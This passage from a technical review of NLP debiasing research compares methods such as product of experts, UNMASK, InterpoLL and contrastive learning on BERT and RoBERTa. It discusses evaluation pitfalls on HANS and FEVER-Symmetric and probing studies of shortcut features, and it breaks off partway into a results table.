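For example, Utama and colleagues compare scores from different versions of FEVER-Symmetric. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues reported a 9.8-point gain from product of experts over their own baseline, but the gain appears to be 3.1 points when their score is compared with Utama and colleagues' baseline.

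The main results table in Li and colleagues' paper has several problems of this kind:

- They cite the original papers for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation, but the scores are those that Utama and colleagues got with a weak model trained on a small sample. Product of experts appears with 80.7% on MNLI's development set, although Clark and colleagues' version scored 83.0%.
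- They give Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' method 76.8% on the development version of MNLI-hard, slightly below standard fine-tuning at 77.0%. According to Wu and colleagues, product of experts scored 78.0% on that version and 76.8% on the test version, so the score is probably in the wrong column.
- Their own baseline seems to be copied too. It matches Sanh and colleagues' baseline to the decimal on five test sets, and Utama and colleagues' on version 2 of FEVER-Symmetric.

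If Li and colleagues copied their baseline score from another paper, that baseline probably wasn't trained for twelve epochs, as their debiased model was. Some of the 6.2 points that soft masking gained on HANS could then come from longer training. Their method starts by fine-tuning an ordinary BERT for twelve epochs, and that model would be a suitable baseline, but they don't report its HANS score.

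### Tuning on the challenge set

Most debiasing methods have settings that a researcher must choose, such as the strength of a penalty. Choosing the setting with the best challenge-set score makes that score too high, because the choice favors settings that scored well by chance. If five settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the best score will be about 1.4 points above their true accuracy on average.

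HANS has no development set, so it is hard to avoid tuning on the test data. Both Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose a setting by its HANS score.

For each of three settings, Lyu and colleagues chose the value with the best HANS score, and they don't name a separate tuning set. One of these settings is a confidence threshold. When the weak model gets an example wrong with confidence above the threshold, their method treats the example as contradicting a shortcut.

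| Threshold | HANS | MNLI development |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66.3% | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 67.1% | 84.2% |
| 0.6 (adopted) | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| 0.7 | 66.8% | 84.2% |
| 0.8 | 64.9% | 84.3% |

Product of experts scored 67.3% in the same paper, so their method beats it only at the adopted threshold of 0.6. They would not have chosen that threshold from MNLI accuracy, which hardly changes and is highest at 0.8. Their FEVER-Symmetric results are better evidence, because nothing in the paper suggests they tuned on either version of that dataset. The method beat product of experts by 1.1 points on each version, but both leads are smaller than the spread between runs.

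Tuning on a challenge set also undermines the claim that a method works on unknown shortcuts. The examples in HANS were built to expose the word-overlap shortcut, so a researcher who tunes on them uses knowledge that would not be available for a new dataset.

Utama and colleagues avoided tuning on test data by using only training data for tuning. MNLI-hard has a separate development version for this purpose. Wu and colleagues developed their method on that version and also reported results on the test version.

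### Judging a gain within one paper

The best protection against most of these problems is to compare a debiased model only with the baseline in the same paper, and to set the gain against the variation between runs. If the two averages come from $n_1$ and $n_2$ runs with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the standard error of their difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_2^2}{n_2}}.$$

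In Modarressi and colleagues' rerun of Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' code, product of experts averaged 63.63% on HANS with a standard deviation of 1.90, and standard fine-tuning averaged 62.85% with a standard deviation of 2.69. Each average covers six runs, so

$$63.63 - 62.85 = 0.78, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1.90^2}{6} + \frac{2.69^2}{6}} \approx 1.34.$$

The gain is about half its standard error, so there is no good evidence that product of experts helped. Now suppose someone compares the same 63.63% with Wu and colleagues' baseline, which averaged 54.36% over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.56:

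$$63.63 - 54.36 = 9.27, \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1.90^2}{6} + \frac{2.56^2}{5}} \approx 1.38.$$

The gain is now nearly seven times its standard error and looks certain, although the debiased model is the same. The standard error does not account for the difference between the two setups, because it measures only the variation between runs within each paper.

A comparison within one paper can still mislead if the baseline is unusually low. Wu and colleagues' best dataset raised BERT's HANS score by 13.3 points, with a standard error of about 2, so the improvement over their own baseline is real. But the resulting score of 67.7% is only about five or six points above the baselines of 61% to 63% in other papers. The published scores are not enough to tell whether their data would also add 13 points to those baselines, or whether part of the gain only made up for whatever lowered their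 own.

### What a fair comparison needs to report

To compare methods fairly, researchers should first run the baseline and every rival method themselves, on the same prepared data and for the same number of epochs. If they copy a score from another paper, they should put it next to that paper's baseline. They should also say which version of FEVER-Symmetric and which half of MNLI's development set they used, and report HANS accuracy separately for entailed and non-entailed pairs.

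Researchers should report how many settings they tried for each method, including the methods they compare against, and which examples they used to choose between those settings. For FEVER, they can use the development half of FEVER-Symmetric version 2 to choose. For HANS, the safest choice is to tune on MNLI alone and then report how the HANS score changes with the settings, as Lyu and colleagues do.

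Finally, researchers need enough runs to support the size of gain they claim, and should report the standard deviation. If HANS scores have a standard deviation of 2.7 points across runs for both models, a three-point gain reaches twice its standard error only with at least seven runs of each model. The researchers in the first table who report their number of runs used between three and six.

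## BERT and RoBERTa under the same debiasing methods

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on HANS before any debiasing, so a debiasing method has fewer errors to correct. Even the baselines for BERT-base differ by more than 10 points between papers, so testing whether a method helps both models equally requires training both in one setup. Ravuru and Srivastava ran the most detailed experiments of this kind. Their pipeline, UNMASK, finds surface cues in MNLI, tests whether each model depends on them, and trains the model to depend on them less.

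### Finding cues and editing them out

The pipeline starts with 5,000 MNLI training examples. GPT-4o receives them in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences. For example, one pattern returns true when more than half the words in the shorter sentence also appear in the other.

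GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the code matched each description. After Ravuru and Srivastava merged near-duplicates, 172 remained. Each of these had to raise the odds of one label by at least half in two separate parts of the data, and the effect had to be significant in both after a correction for the number of tests. Of the patterns that passed, they kept the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision. Three are versions of word overlap and are associated with entailment. Six involve negation or words such as "always" and are associated with contradiction. The last is a hypothesis more than one and a half times as long as the premise, which is associated with neutral.

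To test whether a model uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer. If the pattern goes with label $y$ and the edit changes $x$ into $x'$, the effect on the model is

$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x') - p(y \mid x).$$

A model that relies on the pattern should give $y$ a lower probability after the edit. Ravuru and Srivastava count a model as dependent on a pattern if the average drop is more than three percentage points and is significant at the 1% level.

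By this test, BERT-base depends on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa-base on six. Each model depends on the same patterns across all three random seeds. The table gives the $t$ statistic (the average change divided by its standard error) from one seed of each model.

| Pattern | Label | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 106 | −4.84 | −4.84 |
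| Over half of the shorter sentence's words shared | Entailment | 188 | −4.52 | −4.20 |
| Shared words are over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 141 | −3.85 | −3.53 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 421 | −5.75 | −4.24 |
| A word like "never" or "nothing" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 152 | −4.53 | −2.71 |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times the premise's length | Neutral | 93 | −4.16 | −3.02 |
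| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 78 | −3.13 | −0.11 |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 75 | −3.39 | −1.67 |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 47 | −2.81 | −1.38 |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 27 | −1.64 | −1.52 |

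The identical values in the first row may be a coincidence or a copying error. But the results for the other two overlap patterns are also close, so RoBERTa seems to use word overlap in ordinary MNLI pairs about as consistently as BERT does, though the two models differ on negation.

Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to the three patterns that only BERT exploits, which is too strong. With only 47 edited pairs, a test at the 1% level would miss an effect as clear as BERT's nearly half the time. Agreement between seeds adds little evidence because all seeds use the same edited pairs. In an earlier check on unedited examples, RoBERTa also predicted the pattern's label too often for each of the ten patterns when the pattern was present but its label was wrong.

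The patterns also overlap, because every pair with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis counts as a pair with negation in the hypothesis. RoBERTa depends on the broader pattern, but its $t$ statistic of −0.11 from 78 pairs is decent evidence that it relies little on the narrower one. The counts of nine and six are less informative because they depend on how finely GPT-4o divided up negation and how many usable edits it produced.

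The edits are imperfect. In one example, the premise says that Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may both take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis denies this with "neither" and "no one knows". GPT-4o's edit says that the temples "cannot" take that form because the style is "unknown". This still contains a negation, but the edit passed because the code looks for "can't" and not "cannot". Edits like this would make a model seem less dependent on negation than it is.

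Other edits could have the opposite effect. GPT-4o removes all the patterns in an example at once, so the drop may be larger than removing any one of them would cause. A human reviewer checked 50 edited inference pairs and found that five weakened the original, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". A lower probability of contradiction may be correct for such a pair. Both models received the same edits, so these faults affect the number of patterns each model appears to depend on more than the comparison between them.

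### HANS before and after debiasing

Ravuru and Srivastava then used the patterns to debias both models. A weighted product of experts had the best HANS scores. Its bias-only model receives only a list of the patterns in each example. The training loss also gives more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label, such as a contradiction with high word overlap. The table shows averages over three seeds.

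| | BERT-base, standard | BERT-base, debiased | RoBERTa-base, standard | RoBERTa-base, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS overall | 52.4% | 65.0% | 74.5% | 78.6% |
| Non-entailed, lexical overlap | 9.5% | 55.5% | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Non-entailed, subsequence | 1.4% | 19.3% | 30.2% | 39.8% |
| Non-entailed, constituent | 5.3% | 34.7% | 40.7% | 55.2% |

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa raised the overall score by 22 points, while debiasing BERT raised it by less than 13. RoBERTa with standard fine-tuning scored higher than debiased BERT in every row.

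But RoBERTa's advantage is uneven. It usually recognises that "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". However, it is wrong about 70% of the time on pairs like "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced", where the hypothesis copies an unbroken part of the premise. So although RoBERTa scores 74.5% overall, it does worse than chance on two kinds of non-entailed pair.

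Debiasing also made both models somewhat less likely to predict entailment when it was correct. Based on the scores in the table, accuracy on entailed pairs fell from 99% to about 93% for BERT and from 98% to about 95% for RoBERTa, although Ravuru and Srivastava report more than 97%.

Debiased BERT was also less stable than debiased RoBERTa. With ordinary product of experts, BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs was 51%, 75% and 37% for the three seeds. RoBERTa averaged 88% on the same pairs, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points.

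### Why RoBERTa starts ahead

Three papers tested both base models on HANS after standard fine-tuning. Bhargava and colleagues ran the test twice, once with a widely used training program and once with their own. The table also includes results for the large models where available.

| Source of the scores | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% | 74.5% | – | – |
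| Wu and colleagues | 54.4% | 71.2% | – | 75.7% |
| Bhargava and colleagues, standard program | 54.0% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| Bhargava and colleagues, own program | 69% | 77.7% | 77.8% | 82.1% |
| Korakakis and colleagues | 62.4% | – | 73.8% | 74.7% |

RoBERTa-base scores higher than BERT-base every time, but the gap ranges from about 9 to 22 points, mostly because BERT-base's score varies. When Bhargava and colleagues switched to their own program, BERT-base gained 15 points and RoBERTa-base fewer than five, while accuracy on MNLI hardly changed. Results also varied more between runs with their own program, and they suggest that different batch sizes may have contributed to this.

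Batch size may also be a problem in the UNMASK experiments. Ravuru and Srivastava updated BERT once per 1,024 examples and RoBERTa once per 450. If they used all of MNLI's training pairs, five epochs gave BERT about 1,900 updates and RoBERTa about 4,400. They also list a warm-up of 2,000 steps for BERT, during which the learning rate rises to its full value. If a step means an update, BERT finished training before its learning rate reached that value. This could be why their BERT baseline is among the lowest published, and some of RoBERTa's 22-point lead may come from its longer effective training.

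Training length matters because models learn minority examples late. Tu and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning improves HANS scores, but not when the few HANS-like pairs are removed from MNLI. If pretraining helps a model learn from those pairs, as they argue, RoBERTa's more extensive pretraining could let it learn more from them, or do so sooner.

RoBERTa's scores in the UNMASK experiments fit this explanation. When each nested case is counted once, MNLI has 189 counterexample pairs for lexical overlap, 58 for constituent and 14 for subsequence. RoBERTa's accuracy follows the same order. With only three groups, the match could be a coincidence. The sentences also differ in other ways, and an exact copy of part of the premise may be harder to reject than a rearrangement of its words.

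Size can't explain the difference between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which have the same number of layers. More generally, parameter count alone is a poor guide to how well a model will do on HANS. The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa do better than the base versions, but RoBERTa-base, with 125 million parameters, roughly matched BERT-large, with 340 million, in both of Bhargava and colleagues' setups. ALBERT-base, a related model that reuses the same parameters in every layer, has only 11 million and scored 67% with the standard program, 13 points more than BERT-base.

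RoBERTa's pretraining doesn't guarantee a high HANS score either. Bhargava and colleagues also trained both models with adapters, small layers added to a pretrained network whose original parameters stay fixed. With adapters, RoBERTa-base reached 86.3% on MNLI, about a point less than with full fine-tuning, but its HANS score fell from 73.1% to 57.2%, compared with 51.0% for BERT-base. These are single runs, but they suggest that RoBERTa-base's advantage depends partly on fine-tuning the whole network.

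In another experiment, Bhargava and colleagues found that the two models still share a bias towards entailment. They took training examples on which each model had low confidence in the correct label and inserted random characters into 30% of the content words. Accuracy rose on entailed pairs, by 18 points for BERT-base and 12 for RoBERTa-base, and fell on contradictions, by 29 and 8 points. This is the opposite of what might be expected from a model that relies on overlap, since the insertions leave fewer exact matches between the sentences. Substituting, swapping or deleting characters also moved both models towards entailment. RoBERTa usually changed less, but after deletions its accuracy on contradictions fell by 16 points, compared with 10 for BERT.

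Better pretraining does not help with every shortcut either. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the models on a dataset of online comments in which mentions of certain demographic groups are correlated with the label "toxic". After standard fine-tuning, RoBERTa's accuracy on its worst group of comments was 55.7% and BERT's was 59.0%, the reverse of their order on HANS. Knowledge of sentence structure can help a model reject misleading word overlap, but it probably helps less when the cue is a word for a religion or an ethnic group.

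### Comparing gains from different starting points

In the UNMASK experiments, debiasing added 12.6 points to BERT's HANS score and 4.1 to RoBERTa's, but BERT had nearly twice as many errors to correct. One way to allow for this is to calculate the share of errors that a method removes. If accuracy rises from $A_0$ to $A_1$, both in percent, the share is

$$s = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{100 - A_0}.$$

For the weighted product of experts, this gives

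$$s_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{12.58}{47.59} \approx 26\%, \qquad s_{\text{RoBERTa}} = \frac{4.08}{25.52} \approx 16\%.$$

The table shows the same calculation for the three papers that debiased both models at the same size. Each cell gives accuracy before and after debiasing, followed by the share of errors removed.

| Experiment | Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravuru and Srivastava, base size | HANS | 52.4 → 65.0 (26%) | 74.5 → 78.6 (16%) |
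| Wu and colleagues, base size | HANS | 54.4 → 62.6 (18%) | 71.2 → 76.2 (17%) |
| Wu and colleagues, base size | MNLI-hard, matched | 76.4 → 79.0 (11%) | 81.7 → 83.1 (8%) |
| Korakakis and colleagues, large size | HANS | 73.8 → 78.2 (17%) | 74.7 → 80.1 (21%) |
| Korakakis and colleagues, large size | FEVER-Symmetric | 65.2 → 69.1 (11%) | 68.1 → 74.5 (20%) |

RoBERTa benefits less than BERT in the first experiment, about equally on HANS in the second, and more in the third.

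The ten-point gap in the first row is uncertain. With three seeds per model, the two shares have standard errors of about six and three points, so the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error. BERT's short training may also have made its share larger. If BERT had not yet learned from MNLI's minority examples, a method that gives them more weight could partly be compensating for the short training.

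Part of the gap also comes from the kinds of errors each model makes. On the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, debiasing removed 51% of BERT's errors and 50% of RoBERTa's. The shares were 31% and 24% for constituent pairs, and 18% and 14% for subsequence pairs. The method therefore works best on lexical overlap pairs, which account for about a third of BERT's errors on the non-entailed half of HANS but only an eighth of RoBERTa's. If debiasing had removed the same share of errors from RoBERTa as from BERT in each group, about half of the difference between the models on non-entailed pairs would remain.

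The other methods in the UNMASK experiments also mostly helped BERT more than RoBERTa. Ordinary product of experts removed 24% of BERT's errors on HANS and 14% of RoBERTa's. SCER, which regularises the model's representations against negation, removed 15% and 3%. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned the models on data in which every combination of pattern and label was equally common, each made 9% fewer errors. Retraining only the final layer on such data did not improve RoBERTa's HANS score, and it lowered BERT's MNLI score by 3.4 points without making BERT more robust.

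Just Train Twice, which gives more weight to the training examples a first model got wrong, raised BERT's HANS score by 5.8 points but lowered RoBERTa's by 2.0. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that RoBERTa's errors come from harder problems and that the extra weight makes these problems worse. Wrong labels may also contribute. A stronger model makes fewer errors on the training set, so mislabelled pairs probably make up a larger share of those errors.

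Ravuru and Srivastava also tested the negation cue on ordinary MNLI sentences. Both models did worst on a group of 87 neutral examples containing a negation. Weighted product of experts raised BERT's accuracy on this group from 62% to 73%, removing 29% of its errors. It raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 71% to 77%, removing 20% of its errors, or five examples.

### The same new training data for both models

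Wu and colleagues debiased the training data instead of the model. They first fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on MNLI, so that it could generate a premise, a label and a hypothesis. A RoBERTa-large classifier then removed generated pairs whose label it considered unlikely. To find the remaining shortcuts, Wu and colleagues calculated how far the share of label $l$ among the $n$ examples with feature $x$ is from one third:

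$$z(x,l) = \frac{\hat{p}(l \mid x) - 1/3}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\cdot\frac{2}{3}/n}}.$$

If 53% of the examples with a certain word are contradictions, $z$ is about 4 for 100 examples and 13 for 1,000. The features include single words and two-word phrases, the length of the hypothesis, word overlap, and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT. Wu and colleagues discarded a generated pair if it had one of the features with the highest $z$ for its label. For the version they tested on both BERT and RoBERTa, they added about 360,000 generated pairs to all of their MNLI training data.

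Training on this data removed almost the same share of HANS errors for BERT-base (18%) and RoBERTa-base (17%). RoBERTa-large's HANS score rose from 75.7% to 78.7%, which removed 12% of its errors. The share differed more between the two sizes of RoBERTa than between the two base models, so comparing BERT-base only with RoBERTa-large could make RoBERTa seem to benefit less from the data. BERT's share is uncertain because its HANS scores had a standard deviation of 5.9 points after this training.

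Size had an even clearer effect on MNLI-hard. With the data, RoBERTa-base made 8% fewer errors on the matched half, but RoBERTa-large gained only 0.25 points, less than the standard error of the gain. This may be partly because Wu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large to filter the data. The smaller models could therefore learn from pairs selected by a stronger model, whereas RoBERTa-large was learning from pairs that a similar model could already label easily.

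Debiased BERT-base also scored lower than RoBERTa-base with standard fine-tuning, by nearly three points on the matched half of MNLI-hard and almost nine on HANS. MNLI-hard's sentences come from MNLI, so the difference between the models isn't limited to HANS's templates.

### InterpoLL on the large models

Korakakis and colleagues tested InterpoLL, which mixes the representations of typical and minority examples, on BERT-large and RoBERTa-large. Before debiasing, the two models scored less than a point apart on HANS, whereas at base size RoBERTa scores higher than BERT. InterpoLL removed a larger share of RoBERTa's errors than of BERT's on both HANS and FEVER-Symmetric. On PAWS, the challenge set for duplicate questions, it removed almost equal shares of their errors, 29% for BERT and 28% for RoBERTa.

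The table for the large models has no standard deviations. If these models vary between runs as much as BERT-base did in the same paper, the one-point difference between their gains on HANS is about equal to its standard error, and the 2.5-point difference on FEVER-Symmetric is about twice its standard error.

Size again mattered more than the choice between BERT and RoBERTa. InterpoLL removed 35% of BERT-base's errors on HANS but only 17% of BERT-large's. On FEVER-Symmetric, it removed 29% and 11%. Larger models may already have learned from the minority examples that are easiest to use, leaving mostly errors that are hard to correct.

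However, a higher starting score doesn't always mean a smaller benefit. Three other large models, XLNet, ELECTRA and T5-3B, started between 75% and 79% on HANS, and InterpoLL removed 24% to 27% of their errors. It removed a smaller share for BERT-large, which had the lowest starting score of the four.

The difference in method could also explain why RoBERTa did relatively well with InterpoLL and relatively badly in the UNMASK experiments. Product of experts in UNMASK reduces the influence of named patterns, and RoBERTa already depends less on some of them. InterpoLL uses every example that TinyBERT gets wrong, which gives a stronger model more features to learn from. Testing this explanation would require running both methods on both models at the same size. Korakakis and colleagues ran product of experts only on BERT-base in their main comparison, and Ravuru and Srivastava did not run InterpoLL.

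### How much FEVER adds

There is much less evidence about RoBERTa on FEVER. Ravuru and Srivastava have no FEVER experiments, and Wu and colleagues generated data only for natural language inference, so the FEVER comparison relies on Korakakis and colleagues' four scores for the large models. Their table for these models leaves out accuracy on FEVER's own development set, so we can't tell whether RoBERTa's 6.4-point gain came with lower accuracy on ordinary claims.

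After standard fine-tuning, RoBERTa scored 2.9 points higher than BERT on FEVER-Symmetric but still got nearly a third of the pairs wrong. Despite its better pretraining, it learns FEVER's claim-only cue about as well as BERT does. A model can use word order to correct the overlap shortcut, but when the cue is a phrase in the claim, it has to make better use of the evidence.

Cheng and Amiri (2025), in *FAIRFLOW*, trained BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with another debiasing method on MNLI and two other datasets, but not on FEVER. Their method teaches a model to be undecided about inputs that lack the information needed for an answer. During training, the model receives damaged versions of each example, such as a hypothesis without its premise or sentences with their words in random order. Other versions use only the model's first few layers or set most of the values in its representation to zero.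 An additional loss pushes the predictions for all these versions towards equal probabilities across labels, while the model still learns the correct labels of intact examples. The method should be easy to adapt to FEVER, where a claim without its evidence would be a natural damaged input.

Averaged over the three models, the HANS score rose from 59.7% to 64.9%, removing 13% of the errors, and accuracy on MNLI rose from 84.3% to 85.1%. The average is weak evidence about RoBERTa in particular. The baseline would be 59.7% if RoBERTa scored 75% and the other two models about 52% each, and the same average gain could come from a large improvement in one model or small improvements in all three.

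## What a higher challenge-set score shows

If a debiasing method raises BERT's score on HANS or FEVER-Symmetric, BERT labels more of those examples correctly. The score alone can't establish that the model has stopped relying on shortcuts and learned more about the task, although papers often draw that conclusion. BERT might still represent the shortcut in detail and only give it less weight, or it might have switched to a cue that the challenge set doesn't test. It might also have improved only on sentences like those in the challenge set.

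### Probing for the shortcut

A higher challenge-set score could come from a change in the vector that BERT produces for a pair of sentences, or from a change only in how the output layer uses that vector. Probing examines the vector apart from the output layer. A researcher freezes the trained model, collects its vectors for many examples, and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the examples from the vectors alone. If the probe accurately predicts which pairs have complete word overlap, the vectors must contain information about overlap.

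Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, probed BERT-base for three properties: whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis ("overlap"), whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, and whether the hypothesis, or the claim in FEVER, contains one of 27 negative words, such as "not" and "never". They used equal numbers of examples with and without each property, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Their linear probe could use only a weighted sum of the numbers in BERT's vector.

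A probe's accuracy doesn't show how easily it found the information. Two probes may both reach 90%, although one needed a few hundred examples and the other needed thousands. Mendelson and Belinkov therefore also measured compression, using a method that Voita and Titov introduced in 2020. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the vectors, but only the sender knows the labels. The sender transmits a first small block of labels at the full cost, which is one bit each for a yes-or-no property. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next block more cheaply. A label to which the probe gives a probability of $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, so one predicted with 90% confidence costs only 0.15 bits. They retrain the probe after each block until all the labels have been sent. For $n$ examples and $K$ possible labels, compression is

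$$C = \frac{n\log_2 K}{L_{\text{online}}},$$

where $L_{\text{online}}$ is the total number of bits sent. The better the probe predicts the labels, and the fewer examples it needs to do so, the higher the compression. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, a compression of 3.2 means that about 313 bits were enough, and a compression of 4.8 means about 208.

### Debiased models make the shortcut easier to read

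Mendelson and Belinkov reimplemented all the debiasing methods in one codebase and trained each model with five random seeds, which avoids many of the problems of comparing scores from different papers. The table shows some of their MNLI results. Each HANS column gives accuracy on the non-entailed pairs for that column's heuristic.

| BERT-base | Overlap compression | HANS, lexical overlap | Subsequence compression | HANS, subsequence |
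|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | – | 1.9 | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% | 3.2 | 6.5% |
| Product of experts, overlap features | 4.0 | 65.3% | 4.2 | 17.4% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% | 3.9 | 13.2% |
| Confidence regularisation, small-sample model | 4.6 | 53.2% | 4.3 | 18.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, overlap features | 4.0 | 67.4% | 4.4 | 28.4% |
| Debiased focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% | 4.6 | 45.9% |

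All eight debiased models tested on MNLI did better than standard fine-tuning on both groups of HANS pairs, and the probe could extract the shortcut more easily from all eight. Fine-tuning on MNLI had already made the shortcut easier to extract than it was in pretrained BERT, and debiasing made it easier still.

Mendelson and Belinkov also report that the most robust models tend to have the highest compression, but the evidence for this is weaker. Across the eight MNLI models, the correlation between compression and the gain on HANS was 0.36 for overlap and 0.63 for subsequence. Neither is significant at the 5% level, which requires a correlation of about 0.7 with only eight models. The evidence from varying one method is more convincing. When they raised the setting $\gamma$ in debiased focal loss from 1 to 4, which further reduces the influence of easy examples, compression rose for both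 overlap properties.

The effect on FEVER was much smaller. Compression for negative words was 1.64 in pretrained BERT, 2.97 after standard fine-tuning, and between 3.00 and 3.31 in the seven debiased models. Debiased focal loss with TinyBERT had both the highest compression and the best score on FEVER-Symmetric, 62.2% compared with 56.0% for standard fine-tuning. Product of experts with a claim-only model scored almost as high, 61.9%, but its compression was only 0.03 above that of standard fine-tuning, well within the variation between runs. Debiasing did not remove the information about negation, but only some of the methods clearly made it easier to extract.

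The MNLI negation results also don't fit the pattern well. The debiased models contained slightly more information about negative words than the baseline, yet some of them did no better on MNLI-hard. The correlation between compression and improvement was −0.26.

### Two interpretations

One interpretation is that a debiased model keeps the information about the shortcut but uses it differently. Suppose one number in the vector is +1 when overlap is complete and −1 otherwise, and the output layer multiplies it by a weight of 2 as part of the entailment score. Changing that weight to 0 would stop overlap from affecting the prediction, but a probe could still read the overlap from the vector as well as before.

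A good model may also need this information, since a FEVER model that couldn't detect "not" would misread many claims. Debiasing may even train the model to detect the cue. When the bias-only model is overconfident, product of experts trains the main model to favour the other labels on pairs with high overlap, which requires it to recognise high overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov write that greater extractability is not necessarily bad.

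The less favourable interpretation is that debiasing is superficial. Lyu and colleagues argue that existing methods only change the probability of each label given the shortcut, instead of training the model to represent the task better. In their view, this is why such methods lose in-distribution accuracy. Mendelson and Belinkov also tested whether debiased models encode more grammatical information, such as tense or whether the subject is singular. Compression for most of these properties was slightly higher than with standard fine-tuning, but the difference was usually within the variation between models. They found no general improvement large enough to explain the gains on HANS.

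Probing can't decide between these interpretations because a model may not use all the information its vectors contain. Ravichander, Stacey and Rei make this point in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (2023) and therefore study predictions instead. Ravuru and Srivastava edit a pattern out of an example and measure how the prediction changes, which also comes closer to testing whether the model uses the pattern.

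DFR retrains only the final layer of a trained model and leaves its vectors unchanged, so its results give some evidence that the output layer matters. In experiments by Korakakis and colleagues, DFR raised BERT's HANS score from 62.4% to 72.3%, while overlap compression was 3.0, compared with 2.9 for standard fine-tuning. A ten-point gain on HANS therefore doesn't require a better representation, because the vectors from standard fine-tuning can already contain what the output layer needs. But Ravuru and Srivastava found that retraining the final layer made neither BERT nor RoBERTa more robust on HANS, so the result probably depends on the examples used for retraining.

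### Probing for the correct answer

Researchers can also probe for the correct label instead of the shortcut. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux did this with BERT-large in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning* (2025), using only the entailment and contradiction examples from MNLI. They turned each premise and hypothesis into a question about whether the hypothesis follows, and gave the model one version answered "yes" and one answered "no".

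They compared a supervised probe, a logistic regression trained on the correct labels, with an unsupervised one, contrast-consistent search, which is fitted without labels to find a direction in the vectors along which the "yes" and "no" versions get opposite truth values. A supervised probe might learn part of the task from its own training data, whereas an unsupervised one depends more on structure already prominent in the vectors.

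| BERT-large | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 59% | 61% | just above 50% | just above 50% |
| Fine-tuned on 16,000 MNLI examples | 86% | 72% | 65% | about 50% |
| Fine-tuned on 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS examples | 83–85% | 83–85% | 84% | 62% |

Before BERT-large was fine-tuned, the supervised probe did no worse on HANS than on MNLI. After fine-tuning on several thousand MNLI examples, the probe did worse on HANS, mostly in the last five of the model's 24 layers. On pretrained DeBERTa, a later model on which the probe worked better, it again did no worse on HANS than on MNLI. BERT therefore seems to learn the overlap heuristics from MNLI rather than from pretraining.

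Even after 16,000 MNLI examples, the supervised probe still answered 72% of HANS correctly, so the vectors retained some of the information needed to reject a misleading overlap. Some of that accuracy may come from the probe learning HANS's templates, though. When the model's training data included HANS examples, the supervised probe no longer showed a gap between the datasets, but the unsupervised probe still showed one of 22 points, so running only the supervised probe would have made the problem look solved.

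### A method that reduces extractability

Lyu and colleagues designed their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), to change the vectors themselves. Contrastive learning trains a model to give some pairs of examples similar vectors and others dissimilar vectors. DCT chooses these examples so that a vector based mainly on the shortcut would produce a high loss:

1. TinyBERT, as the bias-only model, finds training examples that it gets wrong with at least 60% confidence. These probably contradict a shortcut.
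2. For each training example, the method picks 150 of these that have the same label but are least similar to it. BERT learns to bring their vectors closer to the example's.
3. It also finds the example with a different label that TinyBERT considers most similar. BERT learns to push this one away, along with other examples that have different labels.
4. The contrastive loss counts for 10% of the total and the ordinary cross-entropy loss for 90%.

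For an entailed pair with complete overlap, the examples to bring closer might be entailed pairs with few shared words, and the one to push away might be a contradiction that also has complete overlap. If the vectors mostly reflected overlap, BERT would place both kinds of example on the wrong side. For a vector $z_i$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DCT}} = -\frac{1}{|S_i^p|}\sum_{j\in S_i^p}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(z_i\cdot z_k/\tau)},$$

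where $S_i^p$ is the set of examples to bring closer, $k$ runs over the examples in the comparison, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar ones.

The table gives averages for BERT-base on MNLI. All the debiased models used the same TinyBERT as their bias-only model.

| Method | Overlap compression | Overlap probe accuracy | Negation compression | MNLI development | HANS |
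|---|---|---|---|---|---|
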